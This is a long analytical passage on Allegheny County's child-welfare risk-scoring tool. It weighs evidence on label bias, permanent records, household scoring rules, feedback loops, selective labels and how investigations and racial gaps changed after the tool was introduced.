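Officials decide whether to remove a child. If officials a decade ago took children more readily from some families than from others that were equally safe, the model was trained on that bias and now gives those families higher risk scores. This is the main objection to the score, and some evidence supports it. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite research from Michigan which found that reports involving Black children were 55 percent more likely to end in foster care than reports about White children with the same potential for future maltreatment. Nobody has shown that Allegheny's courts behaved the same way between 2010 and 2016, but it would be surprising if the county's records were free of the problem.

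The county replies that the outcome is "reasonably independent" of the agency because a judge decides on removal and parents and children have lawyers. I think this is at best a partial answer, because judges rule only on the families the agency brings to them.

Hospital records offer a better test because doctors, not caseworkers, create them. For Version 1, the designers and two physicians at Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh matched the county's reports to the hospital's files. Among children who had scored 20, 3.14 percent had visited the hospital after a physical assault, compared with 0.18 percent of those who had scored 1. For self-inflicted injuries, the figures were 0.65 and 0.03 percent. For accidental falls, which happen in every kind of home, they were much closer, at 5.25 and 3.79 percent. We would expect this pattern if the score tracks danger and not just how often children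 visit the hospital. But the researchers counted visits both before and after the report, and an injury can lead a doctor to call the hotline, which lengthens the child's file.

For Version 2, the designers looked at visits after the report. The odds of a later injury visit were 1.73 times as high for children whose report met the high-risk rule as for other children, and 1.46 times as high for injuries that suggested abuse. The designers also checked cancer, which maltreatment does not cause, because if high scorers had more cancer too, the score would be picking up something other than maltreatment. For all children together, the link with cancer was weak and could have been chance, and they concluded that the tool was identifying children at risk of "abuse-related injuries only".

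The results are less reassuring when split by race. Among children who were not Black, the odds of a cancer visit were 1.68 times as high in the high-risk group, more than chance would easily explain and slightly above the 1.60 for abusive injuries. Some of the link between scores and injuries among these children may therefore come from poor health or from which families use the hospital. Among Black children, scores had no clear link with cancer visits, but their link with abusive injuries was weaker, at 1.23. The score gives some information about harm in both groups, but less for Black children, whom critics worry about most.

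The Colorado evidence is cleaner. Grimon and Mills used hospital records from the whole state, which the model's developers had not seen, and combined six kinds of visit into an index of harm. The six include injuries, assaults and self-harm, and emergencies that better care might have prevented. In the trial's control group, where workers could not see the score, children with higher scores later suffered more harm, and this held across the main racial, ethnic and income groups. Since nobody had acted on those scores, the tool can't have caused the link. Children who entered foster care during the trial also had an index almost half a standard deviation above that of other children, so removal and harm overlap, but only loosely.

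Hospital visits are also an imperfect measure of maltreatment. Grimon and Mills treat injuries as the leading proxy, citing among others a 2020 article by Vaithianathan and colleagues. But the Allegheny tool helps to screen reports of neglect, and a child who goes hungry or misses school may never see a doctor about it. Doctors also have biases. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite studies in which physicians were more likely to report suspected abuse when the child was Black and to overlook it when the child was White. Serious injuries are also rare, even among children with the highest risk scores, about 97 in 100 of whom had no hospital visit for an assault.

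Even a perfect measure of danger would not be enough to decide which families to visit. Grimon and Mills distinguish a child's level of risk from the benefit of one more investigation. A family that the agency has investigated three times in a year may score 20 and gain nothing from a fourth visit, while a first visit to a family with a moderate score might uncover something nobody knew. The model estimates only the risk, and the screener has to judge the benefit.

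## Why do the same families keep scoring high?

The Allegheny model scores a family using its records, some of which count indefinitely. If a caller accuses a forty-year-old father of neglect, a night he spent in the county jail at nineteen still counts, even if he was never convicted. Critics say that such records keep scores high for families who were once arrested, in treatment or on benefits, and that the resulting investigations add new records. Outside researchers have used the county's data to examine closely whether old records keep scores high. The claim that investigations then create a feedback loop rests mostly on argument and on mathematical models of policing.

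### What the 2023 audit tested

In 2021 the county gave the data behind the tool to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a non-profit that does statistical work on human rights. The two groups published their audit in 2023, most fully in the ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details*.

The data covered reports from 2010 to 2014, without names, and had one row for each child in each report and roughly 800 variables. They were nearly the same records that the designers had used to build Version 2. The county also supplied the weights of several versions of the model and three months of live scores from early 2021. The auditors did most of their work on the version in use in July 2021, which they call Version 2.1. (They say Version 3 came later, which doesn't fit the county's date of July 2019 for Version 3. The two may simply number the versions differently.)

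They first counted how often each kind of record appeared in Black households and in others. Like the county, they called a household Black if the data listed at least one person on the report as Black. They then deleted groups of variables, refitted the model using the designers' procedure, and checked how well the new model ranked children whose data had not been used to fit it. With no variables deleted, the AUC was 0.739.

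| Permanent marker in the file | Black households | Other households |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone ever eligible for public benefits | 97% | 80% |
| Anyone ever in the county jail | 65% | 40% |
| Anyone ever on juvenile probation | 27% | 9% |

The benefits markers cover programmes such as cash welfare, disability income and Medicaid, and they include people who were enrolled but never used the benefit. Since nearly every reported family has a marker, it does little to separate one reported family from another and mostly reflects whom people report. The version the auditors studied no longer used these markers, so the 97 and 80 percent describe the files, not what drove the scores in 2021.

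Juvenile probation records matter more, because far fewer families have them and the racial gap is much wider. Of the households with these records, 69 percent were Black. Among children named as victims by a caller, Black children were almost three times as likely as White children to have been on probation, currently or in the past. The records may be skewed. In a plain-language summary of the audit, Gerchick, Jegede and colleagues cite a study that found Black girls in the county were ten times as likely as White girls to end up in the juvenile justice system, and Black boys seven times as likely as White boys.

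When the auditors deleted all the juvenile probation variables, the AUC fell from 0.739 to 0.737. Out of every 1,000 pairs of children in which a court removed one and not the other, the smaller model would rank about two more in the wrong order. But the share of households with probation records that the tool labelled high risk fell by more than 10 percent. Deleting only the permanent markers also lowered the AUC to 0.737, and deleting the permanent markers, the probation records and the behavioural health records together lowered it by less than 0.01 in total.

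These numbers make it hard to defend keeping the probation records. But if the model ranks children almost as well without a set of records, the remaining records must carry much the same information, so most families will keep roughly the same score. In the audit, among reports with five or more individual records, the tool would have recommended investigating 47.4 percent of Black households and 30 percent of others, a gap of 17.4 percentage points. Removing the permanent markers narrowed the gap only to 15.6 points. A tiny change in AUC also doesn't guarantee a tiny change in who is at the top of the ranking, because the AUC averages over the whole ranking and the high-risk rule uses only the top.

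The audit estimates what the tool would have recommended for past reports, not what staff did with live ones. Gerchick and colleagues therefore write only that the design "could have" produced unequal outcomes. The auditors asked the county for comment twice in early 2023 and had received none when they published.

### A higher score is not always a wrong one

The gaps in the table do not show that the model overrates Black families. Its designers checked for this in 2019, using removal as the test. In Allegheny County's published figures, Black children with the high-risk flag were 3.10 times as likely to be removed as Black children without it, and the ratio for other children was 3.20. The designers also noticed a slight difference in how often removal followed the flag, which suggested that scores for children who were not Black were a little too high compared with those for Black children.

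That is some reassurance, but the check relies on removal, so it would miss any bias in which children agencies remove.

Rittenhouse and colleagues cite research finding that poverty is strongly correlated with maltreatment, and recent evidence that it is a cause. They also cite studies in which racial gaps in reports and foster care shrank, and sometimes reversed, once researchers adjusted for income. To that extent a poor family's higher score is accurate, and the unfairness lies in the poverty. Other evidence suggests that agencies find more maltreatment in families they already know. Keddell, in *Algorithmic Justice in Child Protection*, cites a study of parents who had been abused or neglected as children. They were reported to the authorities more often than similar parents without that history, but did not themselves report more physical or sexual abuse. She also cites a New Zealand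 study in which the local office handling a case was the fourth strongest of 15 predictors of a formal finding of abuse, even though an office's habits are not evidence of how safe a child is.

Neither study covers neglect in Allegheny County, but they make it likely that a family's long file reflects both real trouble and close watching, in proportions nobody has worked out.

### Why private treatment leaves no trace

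The county's behavioural health records cover only mental health and addiction treatment that the county paid for or arranged. The version of the score the auditors studied used three items from these records: whether the child named as the victim had any record of such treatment, whether the alleged perpetrator had one, and the number of days since a parent last used the service.

The auditors compared people in the data who were identical on everything the model considers except the perpetrator's marker. Those with the marker scored between 0 and 3 points higher. Three points can move a family from 15, where the screener decides freely, to 18, where the default is to investigate. Many of the conditions behind these records count as disabilities under the Americans with Disabilities Act. The first version of the tool and the version in use when the audit appeared also included diagnoses.

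The list of variables for Version 2 includes a marker for people with *no* behavioural health history. The county holds no record of private therapy, so a parent who sees a private therapist gets the same code as someone who has never needed therapy. The model counts that parent as having no history instead of treating the information as missing.

So the model can learn the link between treatment and removal only from people who used public services. Some of that link may reflect addiction or illness, and some may reflect being poor enough to need a public clinic. The model cannot separate the two, so it applies the same weight to everyone with a treatment record. A better-off family that used private treatment has no such record, and its score is too low if the illness does endanger the child. That fails the child, and critics who concentrate on over-intervention tend to overlook it.

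Dropping benefits records did not take poverty out of the model either, because Version 2 still uses whether Medicaid paid for the child's birth, which parents cannot change afterwards. The county's list of what the model uses includes this item but does not show whether it raises or lowers the score.

Other entries drop out over time. The model counts how many times someone reported the child in the past 90, 365 and 548 days, and how many months a parent spent in jail in the past one and three years. If nobody reports the child for a year and a half, those report counts return to zero. But a separate marker records whether anyone has *ever* reported the child, and another does the same for the alleged perpetrator. The model also counts all earlier reports of certain kinds, such as those alleging a caregiver's drug use, including reports where the investigator found nothing wrong and reports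 that were never investigated.

The auditors call permanent markers a denial of recourse, since no change in behaviour can remove them. Defenders could rightly answer that old facts are sometimes informative, and that a parent's record of violence shouldn't vanish after a year. But leaving the permanent markers out of this model made almost no difference to how well it ranked children, so the county gains little from them.

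### One child's score becomes the family's

The screener does not see a score for each child. In the auditors' example, a caller is worried about a five-year-old who scores 5, but the household counts as high risk because a 15-year-old in the family scores 18. The rule in force in 2024 did not require the young child to be the high scorer, so a 17-year-old with a score of 18 and a five-year-old sister with a score of 3 would also meet it.

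Using the highest score among siblings makes large families look riskier. The top three scores go to 15 percent of children. Suppose three siblings each had an independent 15 percent chance of a top-three score. The chance that none of them gets one is 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 61 percent, so the chance that at least one does is 39 percent. The household would be about two and a half times as likely to meet the rule as a family with one child, even though none of its children is at higher risk.

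Siblings' scores are not independent, because siblings have the same parents and much the same file. If their scores always matched, a household of three children would have the same 15 percent chance of crossing the threshold as a single child. The real chance lies between 15 percent and what it would be if the scores were independent. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that neglect reports list 2.27 children on average, so roughly 30 percent of reports would cross the threshold if scores were independent. The county's figure for Version 2 was 24 percent.

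Version 1 also scored each child's chance of a new report, and the screener saw the highest of all the children's scores for removal and new reports. In the county's example, the older of two children scored 12 for removal and 15 for a new report, the younger scored 7 and 11, and the screener saw 15.

The household rule widens the racial gap. When the auditors scored each child separately, similar shares of Black and other families received each score, except at 1 and 20. When they applied the household rule to the same data, 33 percent of Black households were classed as high risk, against 20 percent of others. Family size may be part of the reason, since reports involving Black children tend to list more children. But it doesn't explain the whole gap, because Black households also scored higher on average than other households with the same number of children.

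There is a reasonable case for using the highest score, because an investigator visits the whole home and should go if any child there is in danger. The county already required staff to assess every child on a report before it had the tool, and the designers described the choice of which child to label the victim as "somewhat arbitrary". Showing only the labeled victim's score could hide a sibling in danger. But the designers mostly tested the model on individual children, while the county uses it on households. When the auditors tested it on households, they sometimes found a lower AUC, more false positives (here, flagged households from which no child was removed) and larger racial differences. Showing the screener all three scores, with the children's ages, would avoid most of this. The screener could then see that the five-year-old scored 5 and decide whether the brother's 18 was relevant.

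### How a feedback loop would work

*New Zealand analysis should (but probably won’t) burst the predictive analytics bubble* (NCCPR, 2016) gives an early version of the argument, in which an earlier report raises a family's score, the caseworker doesn't dare to overrule the computer and confirms the next allegation, and that raises the score again. In Allegheny, investigators never see the score, so it can't sway them in this way, but a loop could still arise through the choice of whom to investigate.

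Suppose there are two groups of 10,000 families, and in each group 5 percent of families, or 500, are harming a child. People report 2,000 families in group A and 1,000 in group B. Assume that reported families are just as likely to be harming a child as unreported families, and that investigators find harm whenever it is there.

The agency first investigates half the reports in each group. It then scores families on its findings so far and shifts more of its 1,500 investigations to the group that looks worse.

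| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Families harming a child | 500 | 500 |
| Reports | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Investigations before scoring | 1,000 | 500 |
| Cases of harm found | 50 | 25 |
| Investigations after scoring | 1,300 | 200 |
| Cases of harm found | 65 | 10 |
| Cases found per 100 investigations, before and after | 5 | 5 |

Before scoring, group A looks twice as dangerous as group B. Afterwards it looks six and a half times as dangerous, though nothing has changed in the homes, and the agency could use the new figures to justify moving still more investigations to group A. The agency finds 75 cases both times, so the shift puts 300 more families in group A through an investigation without reaching any more children.

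But the loop depends on what the agency counts. Group A has a higher rate of findings only when the findings are divided by the 10,000 families in each group. As a share of investigations, findings are 5 percent in both groups, before and after the 300 investigations are moved. A model trained to predict an outcome among investigated children, as the Allegheny tool was trained to predict removal, would detect no difference between the groups and so would not have moved those investigations.

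Such a model can even correct a skew in reporting. Suppose people report families in group A on slight suspicion but families in group B only when they are worried, so that 5 percent of reported families in A are harming a child, compared with 10 percent in B. If investigators visited 1,000 reported families in A and 500 in B, they would find 50 cases in each group. The model would then learn that a report about a family in group B is more likely to involve harm.

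The escape fails if the removals themselves are biased against group A. It also doesn't address the entries the model uses. An investigation may add a case opening or a formal finding to a family's record, and Version 2 counts recent entries of both kinds. If the model's weights stay fixed while high scorers collect more entries, their scores can rise without any new danger. This happens more slowly because most of those counts lapse within 18 months and a high score has no effect until somebody calls the hotline again.

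Suppose people call about families in group A twice as often as about other families, whatever the parents do. A model trained to predict new reports will then rate families in A as twice the risk. Investigating them won't correct the model, since finding a safe home doesn't stop the neighbours from calling. This bias lasts but doesn't necessarily grow. It becomes a feedback loop if visits lead to more calls, for instance because the family now deals with more professionals who must report what they see. Allegheny used a model of this kind as half of Version 1 until 2018, and the hospital data suggested that its scores added nothing to those from the model that predicted removal.

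*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) gives a mathematical model of how such a loop develops in policing. It represents a city's crime records as an urn of red and black balls, with one colour for each of two neighbourhoods. Each day the police draw a ball, put it back and send an officer to the neighbourhood of that colour. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. When one neighbourhood has a crime rate of 10 percent and the other 11 percent, the officer ends up going only to the second. When the rates are equal, the long-run split depends on chance and on the balls in the urn at the start, so the police never learn that the rates are the same.

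Ensign and colleagues then let residents report crimes too, wherever the officer was. This weakened the loop without ending it. If residents' reports match the true crime rates and carry half the weight in the data, their formula no longer gives a runaway loop. The neighbourhood with 11 percent gets about 53.6 percent of the visits, slightly more than its 52.4 percent share of the crime.

Child protection agencies depend on outside reports even more than the police do, since an investigator needs a report before visiting, so a full runaway feedback loop is unlikely. But the police model's mild result assumes that residents report accurately. If people over-report poor or Black families, the loop stabilizes at scores that overstate those families' risk.

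### What nobody learns about closed reports

When an agency closes a report without investigating, it usually doesn't learn what an investigator would have found. Statisticians call this the problem of *selective labels*, because a past decision determines which cases have a known outcome, or "label". The same problem arises in court, where nobody learns whether a defendant who was refused bail would have turned up for trial.

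The Allegheny model learned only from investigated reports, so it may misjudge the kind that screeners always close. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, looked for this problem in 83,311 Allegheny records from 2010 to 2014. They compared a model of what screeners would do with a model of whether a court would remove the child. The removal model also gave a low risk to reports that screeners were almost sure to close. They then added the reports with less than a 5 percent chance of investigation to the data, as if the child had stayed at home, and refitted the removal model. Its overall performance did not change.

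This result is useful for the county, and it arose because screeners were rarely that certain about closing a report, so there were few such cases to add. When the researchers altered the data so that screeners closed many more reports with confidence, the model trained only on investigated cases did badly, and standard tests on those cases did not reveal it. The researchers' test also assumes that screeners are right whenever they agree. It would miss a prejudice that all of them shared, and anything a screener heard on the phone that never reached the files.

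Investigations also change the outcome that the model is trained to predict. Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019) studied this effect in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, using more than 30,000 Allegheny calls. They treated removal as visible only after an investigation, so they instead predicted whether anyone would report the family again within six months.

The researchers trained one model on all the calls, in the usual way. They trained the other only on calls that screeners had closed, so that it estimated what happens when nobody visits. Suppose investigations help a certain kind of family a great deal, and screeners nearly always order one. Few of these families are reported again, so the first model rates them low-risk. A screener who trusted that rating would close their reports, and the help would stop. The second model avoids this mistake because its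 estimates don't include the benefit of a visit.

If the agency had used the first model and investigated about half of all calls, as it did then, it would have closed nearly half of the cases in which a child went into foster care. With the second model, it would have closed 27 percent of them. As a predictor of removal, the first model had an AUC of 0.48, slightly worse than chance, and the second 0.62. Coston and colleagues had to assume that their data included everything that influenced both the screener's decision and the later outcome, which they admit nobody can test.

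This error gives families the agency has helped scores that are too low, whereas critics fear scores that are too high. It can also distort a fairness check. Black families were more likely to be investigated, and Coston and colleagues thought that the investigations had lowered these families' chance of a new report. The second model seemed to fit Black and White families unequally when the researchers compared its predictions with what had happened, but it fitted both well once they allowed for the effect of the investigations.

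The current Allegheny tool was trained only on investigated children, so it doesn't mix investigated families with uninvestigated ones. It therefore predicts what will happen if somebody visits, but a screener deciding whether to close a report would rather know what will happen if nobody does. New reports can be used to predict that because they come in for closed cases too, but they also reflect who is being watched. Removals are less affected by that problem, but they reveal little about the families nobody visited. I don't think either outcome is clearly better to predict, and the county's change in 2018 exchanged one weakness for the other.

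### Has anyone measured the loop?

Nobody seems to have measured the full loop in child protection, in which a score leads to an investigation and the investigation raises the next score, though the danger has not risen. Researchers have studied parts of this loop, mostly in places or periods where no score was in use.

One possible reason is that families in contact with an agency are reported more often because more professionals are watching them. Some have claimed that this "surveillance bias" inflates reporting by half or more. Drake, Jonson-Reid and Kim (2017) tested the idea on 825,763 national records in *Surveillance Bias in Child Maltreatment: A Tempest in a Teapot*. They counted the later reports that came only from mental health and social service providers, since extra contact with services could add those reports, and concluded that the effect is small. This is good evidence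 against a large effect from therapists and social workers, but weaker evidence about teachers and police officers, who may also look harder at a family they know.

*Lifetime rates and types of subsequent child protection system contact* examined children first reported for neglect. Among those reported again whose first and later reporters were both on record, 94 percent had a report from a different source, such as a teacher after a doctor. The researchers saw this as a sign of real and continuing trouble, because people in one service cannot see what another has reported. The finding does rule out one persistent caller as the source of most repeat reports, but several services could still be watching the same poor families closely, each without knowing about the others.

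Allegheny's early figures also fit poorly with the idea that investigations lead to more reports. Allegheny County DHS found that 45 percent of children whose reports it investigated were reported again within two years, compared with 53 percent of those whose reports it closed without investigating. If investigations led to many more reports, we would expect the opposite, particularly as screeners had sent the more worrying reports for investigation. The comparison is rough, because some of the investigated children were in foster care for part of the two years and the county's services may have helped others.

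The county could test the loop by comparing families who score 17 with families who score 18. Their files are nearly the same, but by default the county investigates only those who score 18. Researchers could follow both groups for several years and compare their later scores and their children's injuries, using hospital records the county has already linked to its files. If the families at 18 ended up with higher scores but their children had no more injuries, the investigations would be raising scores by adding to the files, without any sign of greater danger.

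## Did investigations rise in Allegheny County after scoring began?

The share of neglect reports that Allegheny County investigated changed little after scoring began in August 2016. It was about two percentage points lower in the first eighteen months of full use and, once evaluators adjusted for changes in who was reported, about two points higher by 2020. The mix of families investigated changed much more, with staff investigating many more of the children with the highest scores and fewer of the rest.

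These figures compare the periods before and after scoring began. They can't show whether the tool raised or lowered the number of investigations, because that depends on what screeners would have done without it, and different reasonable guesses about that lead to opposite answers.

### A decline that stopped

*Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) compared about 31,000 children named in neglect reports between January 2015 and July 2016 with about 34,000 named between December 2016 and May 2018. It left out the first four months of scoring, when the county scored a report only if a child on it already had a county record, a rule that excluded many newborns.

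Screeners referred 48.2 percent of the children for investigation in the earlier period and 46.2 percent in the later one. The share fell from 53.1 to 50.3 percent for Black children and from 43.7 to 42.9 percent for White children, though the drop for White children is small enough to be due to chance. On these figures alone, intrusion into families fell slightly.

But the share had already been falling before the launch, by 0.45 percentage points a month from January 2015. The evaluators used an interrupted time series, fitting one line to the months before the launch and another to the months after, and the second line was flat. Among Black children the share had been falling faster, by 0.67 percentage points a month, and that fall also stopped after the launch.

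If the earlier trend had continued, the share would have averaged about 40 percent over the next eighteen months instead of 46. By that estimate, the tool and the policies that came with it led to about 110 more children being investigated each month. The evaluators also ran a regression that adjusted for children's ages, household make-up, local poverty and risk scores, but not for the trend. It estimated that 53 fewer children were investigated each month, a difference that could be due to chance.

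The higher figure depends on a decline that could not have lasted. At 0.45 points a month, the county would have stopped investigating neglect by the mid-2020s. The decline also began just as Pennsylvania widened its definition of child abuse and its list of people who must report it, which brought in many more reports. If many of the new reports were mild, screeners would have closed a growing share of them for a while before that share levelled off, with or without a score. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince wrote only that the share investigated "could have continued to decline".

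The small overall fall in the share of children sent on for investigation came entirely from screeners who handled fewer than 350 reports either before or after the launch. Their share fell from 48.3 to 36.1 percent, and nobody has explained why. Among the eleven screeners who handled at least 350 reports in both periods, the share rose from 48.2 to 52.7 percent, though the evaluators warn that these eleven don't represent the whole office.

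The number of children under investigation rose from about 790 a month to about 860 because callers named more children, even though the share of those children who were investigated fell. The tool can't have caused callers to name more children, but families in the county still experienced more children being investigated.

### More visits at the top of the scale and fewer below it

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince published a second evaluation in 2023. They compared the same 2015–16 period with roughly a year starting in late October 2019, when the present cut-offs were in force, and retrospectively calculated scores for children in the earlier period. The table gives the share of children whom screeners sent on for investigation, adjusted for age, race, earlier reports, the pandemic and several other differences.

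| Score group | 2015–16 | 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|
| Default is to close | 33.0% | 25.5% |
| Other low scores | 33.6% | 29.0% |
| Medium scores | 44.6% | 40.8% |
| High scores without a default | 52.8% | 51.6% |
| Default is to investigate | 55.8% | 77.2% |
| All children | 46.6% | 48.3% |

The share investigated rose by 21 points among the highest-scoring children, whom the high-risk protocol covers, which is very unlikely to be chance. It fell in every other group, though the drop was negligible among high scorers without a default. This is good evidence that scoring and its default rules changed which families the county visited. The overall rise of 1.8 points is weaker evidence about intrusion, because it compares 2020 with an average over nineteen months in which the share was falling. The rise from just before the launch was probably larger.

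Without adjustment, the share of Black children under investigation rose from 49.0 to 56.6 percent after scoring began, while the share of White children rose from 42.2 to 43.2 percent. The racial gap doubled, from 6.7 to 13.5 percentage points. After adjustment, the gap narrowed from 5.0 to 3.4 points, though that narrowing could be due to chance.

Part of the raw rise in investigations came from a change in the rule for new reports about families with open cases, whom the agency was already visiting. Until September 2017 staff usually closed these reports, and from July 2019 they usually gave them a full investigation. About 15 percent of the children in the later period belonged to such families.

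Because the adjustment compares children in the same score group, it leaves out racial differences in the scores themselves, which critics care about. If Black families score higher on average, a rule that sends high scorers to investigation will affect more of them, even if staff treat every family with a given score alike. In the ACLU's audit, 33 percent of Black households and 20 percent of others counted as high risk. In the high-risk group, investigation rates rose by about 19 percentage points for Black children and 27 for White children. Very roughly, then, the change added six investigations for every 100 Black families reported and five for every 100 White families. It closed the gap between Black and White families with the same score but left the overall gap in investigations about as wide as before.

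The share of children removed fell while investigations rose. Within 180 days, courts removed about 4.8 percent of all children reported for neglect in the earlier period and 3.8 percent in the later one. Children whose reports the county had closed accounted for about 28 percent of removals before scoring and 12 percent afterwards, so screeners were closing fewer of the reports that ended in foster care. But the county was removing fewer children generally. After adjustment, removals following an investigation fell by a third for neglect reports and by a third for abuse reports, which the tool doesn't affect.

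The evaluators concluded that the tool and the changes made alongside it brought modest improvements, but they acknowledged that the two periods were difficult to compare. The periods are three years apart, the county changed several other rules in between, and the pandemic closed schools, a major source of reports, partway through the second.

### What happened to the racial gap

Rittenhouse and colleagues studied 79,725 neglect reports from January 2010 to September 2019, before the pandemic, and left out families who already had an open case. Two of the authors designed the tool, still work with the county and have interests in a data consultancy. The journal disclosed these ties, and they deserve some weight, but the results can be checked against those of Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, who did not build the tool.

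Before the launch, screeners were 10.9 percentage points more likely to send a report on for investigation if it involved a Black child than if it involved only White children. Afterwards, the gap was 3.3 points smaller. Rittenhouse and colleagues attribute the change to the tool, assuming the gap would otherwise have stayed about the same.

The earlier evaluation casts doubt on that assumption. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's fitted lines imply a gap of about 13 points in January 2015 and only about 5 in July 2016, just before the launch. Over the following eighteen months the gap averaged 7.4 points. If that narrowing was real, the tool interrupted it. Rittenhouse and colleagues also found that the gap was smaller than usual in the quarter before the launch, and that the tool appears to have had no effect when measured against that quarter. They treat the dip as noise because they see no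 steady trend from 2010 onward. Their yearly figures show a sharp drop in 2016, which includes seven months without the tool, and then a partial rebound. The claim that scoring cut the overall gap by a third is therefore fragile.

The finding for the highest scores is much firmer. Among reports scoring 18 to 20, the gap was 9.2 points before the launch and 6.0 points smaller afterwards, and the reduction lasted. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found a similar result using different methods and a later period. In their high-risk group, screeners had been 7.1 points more likely to refer Black children for investigation, and by 2020 that gap had disappeared. Any other explanation for the reduction would have to affect the races differently only among families with high scores. Allegheny County's *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* claims a larger reduction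 of 83 percent, from 10.6 points to 1.8, while the published study gives 65 percent.

The gap in removals also shrank by about half. Before the launch, reports involving Black children were 3.7 percentage points more likely to lead to a removal within three months, and that difference fell by 1.9 points. Investigators don't see the score, so any effect must come from a change in whom they visit. Rittenhouse and colleagues checked the result against abuse reports, which would show any general change in how courts and investigators treated Black families. The estimate fell only slightly, to 1.7 points, but it became less certain, since chance alone would produce a result at least that large between five and ten times in a hundred.

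### How researchers measure an unwarranted gap

A gap in investigations between Black and White children could reflect a difference in danger. To account for this, Rittenhouse and colleagues used a method from Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2023). *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems* compared Black and White children in Michigan who had the same potential for future maltreatment, meaning that both would, or both would not, be maltreated again if left at home. Any gap that remains between such children is unwarranted.

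Nobody can observe this potential directly for every child. Researchers can follow what happens after a screener closes a report, but if the screener sends it on, the investigation may change the outcome. Where cases reach staff more or less at random, researchers can learn from the staff who hardly ever intervene. Allegheny doesn't seem to assign reports at random, so Rittenhouse and colleagues calculated the largest and smallest gaps consistent with the data.

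An invented example shows why the range can be narrow. Suppose screeners investigate 500 of 1,000 reports about Black children and 400 of 1,000 about White children, a raw gap of 10 points. Among the closed reports, 30 Black and 15 White children later come to harm. Nobody knows how many of the investigated children were also endangered, meaning they would have come to harm without a visit, so the researcher tries different numbers. If 70 Black and 35 White children were, screeners investigated 70 percent of the endangered children in both groups, but 47.8 percent of the other Black children and 38.4 percent of the other White children. Averaged over all the children, the unwarranted gap is 8.7 points. If the number for Black children is 30 instead of 70, the gap is 9.8 points. The gap changes little because few children are endangered under either guess.

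In Allegheny, the range for the unwarranted gap was 8.8 to 10.4 points before the launch and 6.2 to 7.2 points afterwards. The gap shrank most among the highest scores, but well over half of it remained overall.

These figures depend on how the researchers define harm. Baron and colleagues used a new investigation within six months. Rittenhouse and colleagues used foster care placement within six months of a closed report, because the tool has no direct influence on that decision. They say that new investigations give similar results. If courts remove Black children more readily than equally safe White children, placement overstates the danger to Black children and makes the unwarranted gap look smaller than it is. This bias would affect the estimates both before and after the launch, so it casts more doubt on the size of the gap than on the finding that it shrank.

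A screening tool can also address only part of the problem. In Michigan, call screeners accounted for at most 19 percent of the unwarranted gap in foster care, and investigators accounted for the rest.

### Did the gap close because the county investigated more White families?

In 2019 Richard Wexler of NCCPR accepted that the racial gap had narrowed but objected that the county had achieved this "in the worst possible way", by drawing in more White families. He thinks the county should instead treat Black families more like White ones.

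Wexler was responding to the 2019 evaluation, and he was partly right about it. The gap that had narrowed in that way was in what happened after an investigation. Among the White children whom the county investigated, the share for whom it took further action, or who were reported again within 60 days, rose from 39.3 to 46.4 percent. The share among Black children hardly changed, from 47.3 to 47.5 percent. Wexler suspects a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which investigators guess that the algorithm prompted the investigation and are afraid to find nothing wrong. That could happen, but it should have raised the figure for Black children too.

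His objection fits the investigation figures less well. The table shows, for each race, the percentage-point change in the share that screeners sent on for investigation under seven comparisons.

| Periods compared | What the researchers allowed for | White | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 and 2016–18 | Nothing | −0.8 | −2.8 |
| 2015–16 and 2016–18 | Age, household, poverty, score | −1.8 | −4.0 |
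| 2015–16 and 2019–20 | Nothing | +0.9 | +7.7 |
| 2015–16 and 2019–20 | Score, age, earlier reports, pandemic | +3.0 | +1.4 |
| 2010–16 and 2016–19 | Nothing | −0.7 | −4.0 |
| 2010–16 and 2016–19 | Calendar year and month | +2.5 | −0.8 |
| 2010–16 and 2016–19 | Year, month, allegation, caller, ages | +1.0 | −1.8 |

In the simple comparisons up to 2019, the gap narrowed because screeners sent fewer Black children on for investigation, while the White share hardly changed. The sixth row, from Rittenhouse and colleagues, supports Wexler, but only weakly. Once researchers adjust for calendar year, the White figure depends on a comparison within 2016, the only year with months both before and after the launch. When they also adjust for the type of report, the White increase shrinks to one point and could be due to chance.

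Wexler's reading holds for families with the highest scores. Among them, the county closed the racial gap by investigating more children of both races, and the share investigated rose more for White children.

The increase alone doesn't show whether those extra investigations of White families were needless. Rittenhouse and colleagues counted two kinds of false positive: investigations with no removal in the next six months, and investigations in which staff substantiated nothing. They counted a report as a false negative if staff closed it and a court then removed a child within six months.

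| Out of every 1,000 neglect reports | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, then a removal | 15 | 12 | 30 | 27 |
| Investigated, no removal | 370 | 356 | 428 | 412 |
| Investigated, nothing substantiated | 217 | 178 | 248 | 202 |

For White families, both the missed cases in the first row and the fruitless visits in the second row fell. If the county had simply investigated more White families, it would have missed fewer children but made more fruitless visits. The fall in both suggests that screeners got better at picking out the families whose children courts would remove. A general change in investigators' habits doesn't explain the improvement, because the share of abuse reports with nothing substantiated rose over the same years.

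Among families with the highest scores, investigations without a removal rose for both races, an increase the average does not show. Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that these families may gain from services even when no child is removed, which is plausible but an assumption. They also treat a removal as proof that the investigation was needed. Wexler, who believes agencies remove far too many children, would not accept that.

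His remedy, treating Black families like White ones, could leave more Black children in dangerous homes. Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2024), in *Unwarranted Racial Disparity in U.S. Foster Care Placement*, found that the unwarranted gap in placement rates between Black and White children was five times as large among children who would suffer further maltreatment at home as among those who would not. This may mean that agencies leave too many White children in dangerous homes. The national gap shrank between 2008 and 2020, mainly because agencies placed fewer endangered Black children in care, and Baron and colleagues warn that this may have put those children at greater risk.

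### What a before-and-after comparison leaves open

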